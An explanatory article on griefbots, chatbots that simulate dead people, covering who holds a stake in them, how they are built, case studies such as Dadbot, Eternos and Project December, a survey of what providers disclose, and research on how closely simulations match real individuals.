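# Chatbots that simulate deceased people and what they should be aligned to

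## What is a griefbot, and why is it unclear whom it should serve?

A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates a particular dead person. Someone, usually a relative, gathers material about that person (text messages, emails, voice recordings, sometimes little more than a written description) and uses it to steer a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, so that its replies resemble the dead person's. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the builders' aim as making the vocabulary, humour and habitual preoccupations feel characteristic of that person. Other names are deadbot, deathbot, thanabot, ghostbot and postmortem avatar. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) found that writers use such terms more or less interchangeably. "Griefbot" is a slightly loose word, since people also grieve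 for the living, such as a parent with advanced dementia, but it usually refers only to chatbots that imitate the dead.

Mourners have long kept reminders of the dead, most of which are fixed. A saved voicemail plays the same words every time, and a memorial page holds only what the dead person posted and what friends added afterwards. Most griefbots, by contrast, produce sentences that the dead person never wrote, including sentences about events after the death. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, reserve the term "generative ghost" for systems with this ability, some of which might also act in the world, for instance by earning money for the heirs. The griefbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his late father, Fred, which the family call Fredbot, is not a generative ghost, because it answers questions only with exact quotations from Fred's letters and other papers.

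A griefbot is also much less than an uploaded mind. Uploading, which is hypothetical, would copy a person's mind into a computer so that the person, or at least a thinking duplicate, could carry on. A griefbot's makers have no access to the mind. They work from traces the person left, so anything the person never wrote down or told anyone is missing.

### From memorial pages to language models

The idea of a griefbot is older than the technology needed to build one. Hatherley and colleagues trace it to a 1995 publication, and the first online graveyards date from about the same time. In 2013, a service named LivesOn promised to keep posting on users' Twitter accounts in their own style after they died. That February, the British television series *Black Mirror* broadcast "Be Right Back", in which a woman talks to a chatbot built from her dead boyfriend's messages, moves on to phone calls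 with it, and then orders an android copy of him, which she ends up keeping in the attic. The engineer Eugenia Kuyda saw the episode after her friend Roman Mazurenko died in an accident. She trained a neural network on his text messages anyway and released the result to the public in 2016. Some of his friends and family welcomed it, and others found it disturbing.

Kuyda could do this because she ran a chatbot company. Large language models have largely removed that requirement because they can write fluently without any of the dead person's messages. In 2021 the press reported that Joshua Barbeau had used a website then running on OpenAI's GPT-3 to exchange messages with a simulation of his fiancée, who died in 2012. In 2024 Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska judged that almost anyone could make a griefbot. Asked how realistic "Be Right Back" was in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect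 digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska said that we had already reached what it depicts, except for the body.

### The people with a stake

With most software, the person it is meant to suit is the person using it. A griefbot separates these two roles, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish three. The data donor is the dead person whose messages and character the griefbot draws on. Some donors build their own griefbot before they die, some agree to let a relative build one, and some never know about the plan. The data recipient is whoever holds the donor's data after the death, often because the donor sent them the messages. The "service interactant", or user, is the living person who talks to the griefbot.

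One person can hold two of these roles. A daughter who uploads her father's texts and then chats with the resulting griefbot is both recipient and user. A father who prepares a griefbot for his children is both donor and paying customer, and the children become users without having asked for it.

The provider and the dead person's other relatives are also involved. The provider is the company that runs the griefbot, or the general chatbot underneath it, and its staff decide on the instructions, the price and how long the service lasts. A user's brother may never open the app, but it imitates his father too, and some of the messages it contains may be about him.

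Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented a case in which the interests of nearly all these people conflict. Henry, who is sixty-seven and in palliative care, secretly builds a griefbot of himself with a fictional service named Stay. He wants his grandchildren to know him, and he thinks it would be a good way to say farewell to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. After the funeral, both receive a link. The daily conversations comfort Rebecca at first and then wear her out, but she feels guilty about stopping. Simon would rather grieve in his own way and ignores the link, so the system sends him reminders, some written in his father's voice. When Rebecca asks the company to switch the griefbot off, it refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance and the contract is with him.

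Henry meant well, and the company can cite a promise it made to a dying customer. But nobody decided beforehand whose wishes would count once the donor was dead and the users disagreed.

### Seven design choices

Griefbots vary considerably, and some disputes about them concern only one design. Morris and Brubaker classify the possible designs along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the makers decide | Example |
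|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Whether the donor creates the griefbot or somebody else does, with or without permission | A dying mother trains her own; a son builds one from old emails |
| Deployment timeline | Whether it starts running before or after the death | An assistant that answers a living woman's email and stays on after she dies |
| Anthropomorphism | Whether it is presented as the dead person or as a source of information about them | "I love tulips" against "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip" |
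| Multiplicity | One griefbot for everybody, or several | One for the widow, another for former colleagues |
| Cutoff date | Whether it stays as the donor was at death or changes | A simulated child who remains seven, or who grows up |
| Embodiment | Text on a screen, or a body of some kind | A chat window; a robot or a virtual-reality figure |
| Representee type | A human being or an animal | A grandmother; the family dog |

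The two options under anthropomorphism are first-person mode, which Morris and Brubaker call "reincarnation", and third-person mode, which they call "representation". The tulip sentences come from *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), in which sixteen bereaved people tried both. Either mode can produce a grounded answer, meaning one that can be traced to something the dead person said, wrote or recorded, and either can produce an invented one. In another of the paper's third-person examples, the chatbot tells the user that Jenny misses her, which nobody could trace to a record.

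The choices also affect each other. Suppose a donor carefully tunes her own griefbot and approves it. If its makers then let it take in family news and world events for ten years, it may differ from her in ways she never saw, and her approval covers less and less of what it tells her family.

### What mourners do without a chatbot

Older theories of grief held that mourners have to confront the loss, work through it and detach themselves from the dead. Many researchers now think that keeping an inner relationship with the dead person, called a continuing bond, can be a normal part of mourning. It may centre on objects, such as photographs, clothes or a grave. It may also consist of experiences, such as sensing the person nearby, hearing their voice in one's head or talking to them aloud. Hatherley and colleagues list what mourners get from it, including a chance to say goodbye, settle unfinished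 business or ask for advice. They add that many people hide the habit from friends for fear of seeming ill.

A continuing bond with a dead person can be normal without being good for the mourner, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* (Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen, 2022) reviewed fifteen studies and found that people described mostly positive experiences, but rated the quality of the research as only fair at best. *Still With Me?* (Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 364 bereaved people in Germany. It separated internalised bonds, where the mourner draws security from the thought of the dead person, from externalised ones, meaning illusions or hallucinations of them. Both kinds were associated with more severe grief and more personal growth. These correlations don't show whether the bonds worsen grief or more severe grief strengthens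 the bonds.

In ordinary continuing bonds, people talk at gravesides and write messages on memorial pages, and they imagine the dead person's replies. Morris and Brubaker observe that nobody can infer from the benefits of these one-sided conversations what happens when a griefbot answers.

A second theory, the dual-process model, concerns timing. Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, psychologists at Utrecht University, proposed it in 1999, and their 2016 paper *Overload* restates it briefly. Bereaved people face two kinds of strain. One comes from the loss itself, such as missing the person, going over the death, and visiting the grave. The other comes from everything the death has changed, such as money, housing, childcare, and their sense of who they are. According to the model, people adapt by alternating between the two, confronting one while avoiding the other, and they also need time off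 from both. Stroebe and Schut use the term chronic grief for when someone focuses almost entirely on the loss and makes no progress in coming to terms with it. Someone who becomes absorbed in practical life and never faces the death has the opposite problem.

Reminiscing with a griefbot is part of coping with loss. But a widower might also ask his wife's griefbot how she cooked a favourite dish, which is closer to rebuilding a life without her. This model of grief gives a reason to ask what a user is doing with the griefbot, and what it displaces, before asking how many hours they spend on it.

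Prolonged grief disorder is grief that stays intense and disabling for an unusually long time. The two main diagnostic manuals define it differently (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024, *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*). Both require persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, serious impairment in daily life, and a reaction that clearly exceeds the norms of the mourner's culture. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 also requires that the grief has lasted at least six months and that the person shows further signs of emotional pain, but it sets no minimum number of signs. The American DSM-5-TR requires that at least twelve months have passed since the death (six for children and adolescents) and that the person has at least three of eight further symptoms, such as numbness, disbelief or a sense that life is meaningless.

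Most mourners never develop prolonged grief disorder. Treml and colleagues put the rate at 4.7% under the American criteria and 5.4% under ICD-11 in a representative sample of 1,062 bereaved Germans. The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* gives a range of 4% to 15%. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, thinks the true figure is nearer 3% or 4%, and offers a good explanation for the higher estimates, which is that people in severe grief are more likely to volunteer for studies of grief. Surveys that rely on volunteers find about three times the rate that random samples do. So a griefbot's typical user is probably not ill, but a few users will be, and it may be hard to tell which ones from a chat window.

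### "Do you forgive me?"

Suppose a woman quarrelled with her father and had not spoken to him for a year when he died. She has hundreds of his messages about football, train times and her children's birthdays, but none mentions the quarrel. She has a griefbot made from the messages, and after a few pleasant exchanges she types, "Do you forgive me?"

At his grave she would have had to supply the answer herself, and she would have known it was hers. Fredbot's method would return one of his old sentences, whether or not it fit her question. A griefbot that runs on a language model will normally generate a reply whether or not his messages contain one, and it can produce "Of course I do, love" as easily as the name of his football team. That reply would be a comforting invention, a soothing answer given in the dead man's name that no record supports, though a cold "no" would be invented too.

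Better imitation doesn't remove the difficulty. Fidelity, or how closely a griefbot matches its donor, covers facts, style, values and likely judgements, and a griefbot can match the donor in some of these but not others. It may get his spelling mistakes and pet names exactly right while whether he forgave her remains as uncertain as when he died.

So somebody has to decide which wishes, interests or standards the reply should follow. In AI research, the ones a system's makers choose are called the alignment target, and alignment means getting the system to behave in line with them. The reply to the daughter's question has at least five possible targets.

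- The donor's wishes: the griefbot should reply only as her father wanted it to after his death, and if he wanted no griefbot, there should be no reply.
- The donor's likely answer: it should give the reply he would most probably have given, even if he was a man who held grudges.
- What the user wants to hear: it should tell her yes, if yes is what she came for.
- What is good for the user: it should give whatever reply will leave her better off in the months ahead, whether or not she would have chosen it.
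- The truth about what is known: it should tell her that he left no word about the quarrel, along with anything in his messages that bears on it.

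## How are griefbots built, and who offers them?

A griefbot can reply with a recording of the dead person, a line that a relative wrote in advance, or a new sentence from a language model. The last two look the same in a chat window. How the bot is built determines whether anyone can check a reply against something the dead person said, and how much material that person needs to have left behind.

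### The main building methods

The most literal method matches recorded answers to questions. The donor sits for interviews, and the software stores each answer with the questions it fits. When a user asks something, the software plays the answer that matches most closely. *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* (Grieshaber and Hadero, 2024) describes StoryFile, a Californian company that does this with video. Every word is the donor's own, but the software can give a false answer by playing a true statement in response to the wrong question. It also has no clips to play on subjects the donor never discussed.

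Some griefbots retrieve passages from an archive of existing material, such as letters, emails or diaries. The donor need not have known that a griefbot would be built, but must have written a good deal. A program divides the archive into passages, compares the user's question with each one, and returns the closest. Fredbot uses this method and answers only in exact quotations, which are easy to trace. Other systems pass the retrieved passages to a language model, which writes a new reply from them. That reply may mix what the donor wrote with what the model added, and the user can separate the two only if the software also shows the passages.

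Building a griefbot with a prompt takes much less material. The builder writes a short description of the donor, adds a few sample messages, and gives both to a language model as instructions before the conversation starts. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, tried this with Seance AI, a service that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to stage mock séances. Uploading their own emails produced formal replies, while uploading WhatsApp messages produced short sentences, emojis and exclamation marks. Prompts can also be very long. Turchin, who built a simulation of himself, used a list of facts, a file of memories and a file on his style. A longer prompt gives the model more true material but doesn't stop it from inventing details to fill gaps, so a reply can be traced only where its content appears in the prompt.

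Fine-tuning changes an already trained language model by continuing its training on the donor's messages, often arranged in pairs of what somebody wrote to the donor and what the donor wrote back. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that replies like the donor's become more probable. Fine-tuning takes far more text than a prompt, and it is better suited to teaching a writing style than to storing facts reliably. It also makes replies the hardest to trace to their sources, because nothing links a reply to a particular message. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a provider fine-tunes its models. For example, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy describe the "Versonas" of the company You, Only Virtual, made from social media posts, text messages and voice recordings, as evolving through machine learning, which could mean fine-tuning or another method.

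Voice cloning and video avatars can be added to any of these methods. A voice-cloning program learns the sound of a voice from recordings and can then read out any text. A video avatar does something similar with a face, and the cheapest versions need only one photograph. The words still come from the underlying method, so a cloned voice can read a real letter and an invented one in the same tone.

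### Dadbot: a script written by a son

In 2016 the American journalist James Vlahos learned that his father, John, had stage IV lung cancer. In *A Son's Race To Give His Dad Virtual Immortality*, Vlahos describes recording more than a dozen conversations with his father, each lasting an hour or more. The transcripts came to 91,970 words. That August he began turning them into a chatbot with PullString, a program for writing the dialogue of talking toys and game characters.

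Vlahos wrote all of the bot's lines himself. PullString could recognise different wordings of the same question, but it did not compose replies. He typed "How the hell are you?" as an opening line, then about a dozen replies that a relative might give, such as "fine" or "bad", and then a response to each. For anything he had not foreseen, he supplied a vague fallback, "So it goes." He did this for months. The finished bot had a central menu from which users could choose a part of John's life, such as Greece, college or his career, and each part split into further topics. He also wrote hundreds of variants of common phrases so that the bot would not repeat itself. In Texas Public Radio's *Creating A 'Dadbot' To Talk With A Dead Father* (2017), an interviewer asked whether he had really typed in all of his father's possible answers, and he said yes.

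Much of the script came from the transcripts, and some replies were audio clips of John singing or telling a bedtime story he had made up for his children. The family could check some of it from memory. Longreads' *A Son's Ambitious Plans to Give His Father Everlasting Artificial Life* (2017) reprints a scene in which the bot gives James's mother one of her husband's stock grammar lectures, and she answers that she has heard it a million times.

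But James also wrote lines himself. He scripted "I wish I could be there to celebrate with you" for family birthdays, and reworded another line because his father would never have ended a sentence with a preposition. He worried about how far he could condense John's words, and whether to add remarks that John would probably have made. So a scripted reply always has a human author, who may not be the person who died. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, judge that Dadbot's sources are comparatively easy to inspect. That seems right for the songs and stories, but a relative who received the birthday message could not have told from the screen whether John or James had come up with it.

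The script also limited what could go wrong, because Dadbot could misread a question but could not make up new opinions, such as a view on next year's election. Vlahos writes in *Dadbot, Wifebot, Friendbot* that he never wanted a version of his father that kept learning about the world and reacting to it. Dadbot went live on Facebook Messenger in November 2016, and John died the following February. After Apple bought PullString in 2019, Vlahos could still run Dadbot on his own computer, but other relatives could no longer reach it remotely.

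### Eternos: a cloned voice and new sentences

Michael Bommer, an entrepreneur in Berlin, was dying of colon cancer when his wife, Anett, told him that she would miss being able to ask him questions. His friend Robert LoCascio ran a company called Eternos, and Bommer became its first client. Grieshaber and Hadero report that the two men built an interactive version of Bommer within two months.

To clone a customer's voice, Eternos had them read 300 phrases aloud, such as "I love you" and "the door is open", and a computer then took two days to model how they sounded. Some prompts were meant to draw out feeling and so capture what LoCascio calls the "emotional voice". In Kushner's *My AI Mom*, for example, a journalist's mother has to read out that she needs a hiding place. Customers also answered questions about their lives, political views and personality to provide the content. An in-house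 model, together with language models from Meta, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral, then composed replies, which the cloned voice spoke. In 2024 the set-up cost $15,000.

Bommer demonstrated the result to the reporters. Pretending to be his wife, Anett, he asked it whether it remembered their first date, twelve years earlier. The voice answered that they had met online, that he had felt she would suit him very well, and that this had turned out to be "100% confirmed". Bommer may have told that story in much the same words during the recordings, or he may have supplied only the fact that they met online and a language model added the rest. A listener cannot tell from the audio. Bommer was there and could tell, and Anett could probably judge this particular memory. But the family might have nobody who could check an answer about his childhood, or about something that happened after his death.

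LoCascio said that the rights to the AI belong to the person it imitates, who can pass them on to relatives like any other asset. Those rights may well cover the recordings and the voice model, but they cannot give the family ownership of the outside language models, and a different model might turn the same recordings into different answers. Comparing Bommer's griefbot with Dadbot, Shi and DiFranzo note that Bommer authorised his as clearly as anyone could, but that its later behaviour depends much more on a company than Dadbot's did.

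### Project December: a paragraph and a few old messages

Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, had much less material, because Jessica Pereira had been dead for almost eight years and had never recorded anything for a griefbot. In September 2020 he paid $5 for an account on Project December, a website by the game designer Jason Rohrer. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, an annotated version of Jason Fagone's newspaper story about the case, describes what Barbeau did.

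To make a custom chatbot, users had to give the site a name, an example of something the character might say, and an introduction describing who was talking to whom. Barbeau had kept all of Jessica's texts and Facebook messages. He found a few that sounded like her in a minute, and spent an hour on the introduction. In it, he gave the dates of her birth and death and wrote that she believed in astrology and numerology and loved her boyfriend very much. He ended by describing the conversation as one between a grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost.

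The site ran on GPT-3, at that time OpenAI's most advanced language model. A model of this kind estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Rohrer told the programming podcast DevNews that "all it does is complete text", and that his own software turned this into a conversation. The general technique is simple:

1. The software joins the introduction, the sample messages and the conversation so far into a single document.
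2. It ends the document at the point where the character's next line should begin.
3. The model continues the document, and the software shows the user the new line.
4. The user types an answer, the software adds it to the document, and the process starts again.

This explains one of the best-known exchanges in the story. When Barbeau asked whether it was really her, the chatbot replied "Of course it is me!" and reminded him that he was madly in love with her. GPT-3 could produce this reply even if Jessica had never written anything like it, because it was a plausible next line in the scene Barbeau had written about a grieving man and the ghost of the woman he loved. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about half a trillion words, nearly all by other people, and Jessica's contribution was a few lines chosen by someone who knew her well.

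Rohrer never had official access to GPT-3. A Twitter follower had sent him a login from OpenAI's closed testing programme. On 1 September 2021, some weeks after Fagone's story appeared, Rohrer posted an email from OpenAI that he called a "death sentence" for Samantha, the site's best-known ready-made character, NDTV reported. According to Futurism, the company had told him either to dilute the project to prevent misuse or to shut it down.

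Accounts of what happened next differ. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, call the cut-off temporary and attribute it to concerns about chatbots that mimic real people without consent. But they also write that Project December reinvented itself with its own models, which suggests that it did not regain access to GPT-3. Fagone had noted that the site could switch to GPT-J, a somewhat weaker open-source imitation of GPT-3. Even after OpenAI withdrew its model from the site, anyone with another language model could still write the paragraph and paste in the messages.

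### Using a general chatbot

Many people therefore skip the specialist companies. They describe the dead person to a general chatbot or a companion app and ask it to play the part. Grieshaber and Hadero interviewed Robert Scott, from North Carolina, who uses the companion apps Paradot and Chai AI to imitate three daughters he has lost. He lost one to miscarriage and another shortly after birth. Neither left any words to imitate, so everything their characters say comes from Scott's descriptions and the model. He has set up events for his eldest daughter's character that she never lived to see, such as her school prom. He knows the characters are not his daughters, and says the conversations help.

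General chatbots differ in whether they will impersonate a dead person. In a preliminary test, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025, *Dead Men Tell No Tales*) found that ChatGPT declined and Replika, a companion app, agreed. These results may not hold for later models or differently worded requests. ChatGPT evidently does not refuse every imitation of a private individual, since Turchin has published his simulation of himself as a custom version of it. Spitale and Germani add that OpenAI's policy now requires a label on chatbots that simulate private people. A user who describes her mother in an ordinary chat has no obvious place to put that label.

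People with technical skills can build something more elaborate at home. UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life* describes the "Grandpabot" that a man named Ahmad made so his children could get to know his late father. Ahmad used letters and other writings, but found his recordings of conversations with his father the most valuable, partly because many of them resembled interviews. He finished the first version in 2016 and has been updating it since, and his children have grown up with it.

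People who simulate a deceased person in a private chat, without buying from a griefbot company, are hard to count. These chats have no product page or sales record, so surveys of the industry probably miss much of what mourners do.

### What is on sale

Commercial services cost anywhere from a few dollars to as much as a car. Companies in this business change their products, names and owners quickly, so the dates in the table matter.

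| Service | How the replies arise | Price and status, with date |
|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | Finds and plays the donor's recorded stories; also works with Alexa | Available in June 2025 |
| Almaya | An AI guide finds the donor's recorded videos | Available in June 2025 |
| StoryFile | Plays the recorded video that best fits a question | Reorganising under bankruptcy protection in June 2024 |
| Eternos | Language models compose, a cloned voice speaks | $15,000 to set up in June 2024; has since changed its name and business |
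| You, Only Virtual | Generates text and speech from messages, posts and recordings | Available in June 2025 |
| Seance AI | Generates text from a description and writing samples | Free, with extras such as a voice for $10, in June 2024; available in June 2025 |
| Project December | Generates text from a questionnaire | $10 for a simulated conversation in June 2024 |
| Basic Chinese avatars | Animate a photograph and make it speak | From ¥20, about $3, in 2022–2024 |

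A more expensive griefbot does not necessarily stay closer to what the donor said. The $15,000 voice from Eternos and the $10 chat from Project December both produce sentences the donor never said, although Eternos starts from the donor's own answers. HereAfter AI, which grew out of Dadbot, uses only the donor's recordings. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy gave HereAfter AI and Almaya twenty recorded memories each and found that both used AI to organise and find material but not to generate it.

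Eternos largely left the field in late 2025, when it became Uare.ai and turned to making AI versions of living professionals. At about the same time, 2wai, an American start-up co-founded by the actor Calum Worthy, released an app that makes talking avatars from phone footage. It advertised the app with a film in which a dead grandmother's avatar talks to her grandson as he grows up. In South Korea, DeepBrain AI introduced a video-avatar service called Re;memory in 2022. The service originally required the donor to be filmed while alive.

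The Chinese market seems to be much larger than these names suggest. Spitale and Germani cite an engineer who said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead around the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival. They also report that the technology company SenseTime had a digital copy of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, give a speech months after he died. Shi and DiFranzo cite a 2024 newspaper investigation that found people selling courses on making such recreations. New companies were still entering the American market in 2026. In July, CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* described start-ups that build simulations from emails, photographs and voice recordings.

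### What providers disclose

Shi and DiFranzo checked how much outsiders can find out about who may create a griefbot, where its answers come from and how to get rid of it. These details matter to people choosing a service or objecting to one. They searched the web, app stores, product directories and the research literature, and closed their list on 30 April 2026 with 93 systems. One researcher then read each system's public pages, including its terms, privacy policy, help pages and prices, and classified what they disclosed.

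Only 29 of the 93 are griefbots, meaning services that represent dead people by AI or similar means. Another 24 are static memorials to people, and 17 commemorate or imitate pets. The remaining 23 are persona apps, companion apps and voice or image tools that people could use to imitate the dead. Shi and DiFranzo called information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or generic, or if people had to contact the company to get it.

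| Thin information about | All (93) | Human memorials and afterlife services (53) | Related tools (23) | Pets (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to the system or may create it | 82 | 51 | 14 | 17 |
| How to object and get a remedy | 82 | 49 | 18 | 15 |
| How to delete or export material | 77 | 45 | 20 | 12 |
| Where the output comes from | 44 | 19 | 19 | 6 |

All 24 static memorials fell short on consent or authority, so 27 of the 29 afterlife services must have too. The standard was fairly demanding because it covered both whether a provider verifies that the represented person agreed and whether its pages explain what happens when relatives disagree. On verification alone, 65 systems had thin information: 53 relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material, and 12 were unclear. In 14 systems the represented person made the recordings or profile, 11 described an identity check,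 and 3 worked through contracts with organisations.

For objections, 52 systems offered only a general report form, 12 gave an email address and 18 had no visible option. Only 11 described a clear procedure for impersonation complaints or takedowns. Someone who objects to a sibling's griefbot of their father would usually find a contact form, with no information about whether the company would pause the griefbot or who would decide. Deletion was mostly available on request (53 systems), but only 15 systems offered a clear way to export the material users had provided. A family that wants to leave may therefore have to choose between keeping the griefbot and losing that material.

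These figures describe only public pages. Shi and DiFranzo opened no accounts, bought nothing and sent no deletion requests, so a company with good private procedures could still score badly. They searched mainly in English, and write that their list cannot represent China, South Korea or Japan. Small, short-lived and app-only products were also easy to miss. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. When they removed 20 systems about which they had little confidence, the proportions barely changed, and 64 of the remaining 73 still had thin information on consent or authority. A few badly documented products are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check does not test the coder's judgement.

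Shi and DiFranzo classified 93 systems by the source of their output. They found 45 limited to scripts or recordings and only 4 that were source-grounded. Another 17 mentioned safeguards in the model without making clear how its replies relate to the source material, 16 were unclear, and 11 had no visible policy. These figures don't show that about half of all griefbots keep to the record, because the 93 systems include static memorials and pet tributes that hold no conversation. The published totals also don't show how many of the 29 afterlife services have little information about their sources, which could be anywhere from none to 19.

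Labels do not fill this gap. Thirty-four systems clearly marked their output as synthetic, and another 32 relied on context to indicate this. Anett Bommer already knew that a computer was speaking, but she cannot tell from such a label whether her husband ever told the story she has just heard.

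## How closely can a griefbot resemble the person who died?

A daughter who talks to a griefbot of her late father can compare it with his messages and her memory of him. How much she can check depends on which kind of fidelity she means.

A griefbot's resemblance to the person who died is easiest to check on facts. If it names the wrong football team or wedding year, relatives or photographs can reveal the mistake. Manner of speech includes vocabulary, spelling, greetings, jokes and usual message length, and a user can check it by comparing the griefbot's messages with the person's old ones. Values are harder to check, because the person may never have said what they believed about religion or family quarrels, or may have told different people different things. Judgement, meaning how the person would have answered a question that nobody asked them, is likely the hardest. If a user asks "Do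 you forgive me?", only the person who died could have said whether the griefbot's answer was right.

Doctors and relatives face the same difficulty with patients who can no longer decide for themselves. In many countries a relative has to choose what the patient would have chosen, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls the counterfactual question. Nobody can observe the true answer, so researchers ask patients in advance what treatment they would want in an imagined case, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask the person who would decide for them to guess the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study of 50 pairs in which the guesses were right 67% of the time on average, and another of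 60 pairs in which they were right 63% of the time. A widow who says a griefbot's opinion is exactly what her husband would have said is also guessing, and close relatives guess wrong fairly often.

Researchers can test simulations by imitating living people and asking the person and the machine the same questions. These tests are the closest available evidence on griefbots. They probably overstate the resemblance, because living volunteers give interviews and fill in questionnaires, which most of the dead never did.

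### Asking the living person the same question

In an early experiment, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024, *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. According to the 2023 version of the paper, 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, when guessing would have given 20% and the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. But the experiment only tested whether the model's answers looked like Dennett's. An expert could mistake an answer for his even if it asserted something he would have rejected. Dennett died in April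 2024, so nobody can now compare the model's answers to new questions with his own.

Surveys let researchers compare the content of a simulation's answers with the person's own. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views. The participants then took a personality test, answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played games in which they divided real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers told a language model to answer as that person and included the interview transcript, the survey answers or both in its instructions, leaving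 out the answers it had to predict.

The repeat round was needed because people answer inconsistently. Participants gave the same survey answer as before only 79.5% of the time, so a simulation that matched their answers 80% of the time would do about as well as the participants did at repeating their own answers.

The study became known in 2024 for finding that simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation study of Canadian AI policy, still quotes. The figure is easy to misread as 85% of a person, but even guesses that use no information about the individual can score well on this measure. In the current version of the study, which uses the much newer model Claude Opus 5.5, people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Always picking the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of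 the time, which is 75% as accurate. Only improvement above 59.3% can therefore reflect information about the individual. With both interview and survey answers, the simulations reached 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from 59.3% to 79.5%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A "digital twin" here is a language model told to answer as a particular living person. Each of their twins drew on the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. In an earlier study, twins of the same people predicted answers held back from that question set 88% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and 1,784 people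 took part in all.

They scored the twins on closeness and correlation. To calculate closeness, they divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who agree more strongly with a statement have twins that also agree more strongly with it. It is 1 if the match is perfect and 0 if there is none. In the table, the survey column comes from Park and colleagues' experiment and the other two from Peng and colleagues'.

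| What the prediction drew on | Same survey answer | Closeness on new questions | Correlation on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts such as age, sex and education | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | – | – |
| All the material collected | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
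| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

Giving digital twins 500 of a person's answers brought their responses almost no closer to that person's than demographic facts alone did, and random answers already scored 0.629 for closeness. The 500 answers did help the twins reflect differences between people, but the correlation was weak, at 0.20.

A likely reason that Park and colleagues got much better results than Peng and colleagues is that their interviews covered much the same subjects as their survey. A newer model is probably not the whole reason, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Park and colleagues' interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. They warn that an interview about fashion would be little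 use for predicting someone's exercise habits. The daughter's griefbot would probably have the same problem, because her question is about forgiveness and her father's messages are about football, train times and birthdays.

In the same study, predictions based on the self-written paragraph were no better than always picking the most common answer. Joshua Barbeau gave Project December roughly a paragraph and a few old messages. The interviews also didn't improve predictions of how people divided real money, where guessing the average for everyone worked just as well. Two hours of someone describing themselves may not help much to predict how they act when they have something to lose.

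Three of the study's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and two others have financial interests in such companies. They say they collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not get the data. Academics can now get the survey answers by applying, but not the interviews.

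### Passing for a particular person in a chat

Survey answers don't show how a person talks. Three research groups have tested whether a simulation can pass for a specific person in writing, using the person's friends or relatives as judges.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 people in *IMPersona*. Their 114 judges had three-minute chats with either someone they knew or a simulation of that person, then judged which it was. The best simulation, a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to a store of memories, passed as human in 44% of its chats. The best model without fine-tuning, which worked from instructions and a sample chat, passed in 25%, and GPT-4o passed in 5%. The real people passed in 71%.

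In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages to simulate that person. Judges ranked a set of unlabelled answers, one of them real, by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven friends put the real answer first more often than any simulated one. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one method's simulated answers to the real ones, and the friends found that method among the least convincing. Fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, where style matters, while looking up old messages helped more with questions about opinions. So the way a griefbot is built partly determines in which ways it resembles the person.

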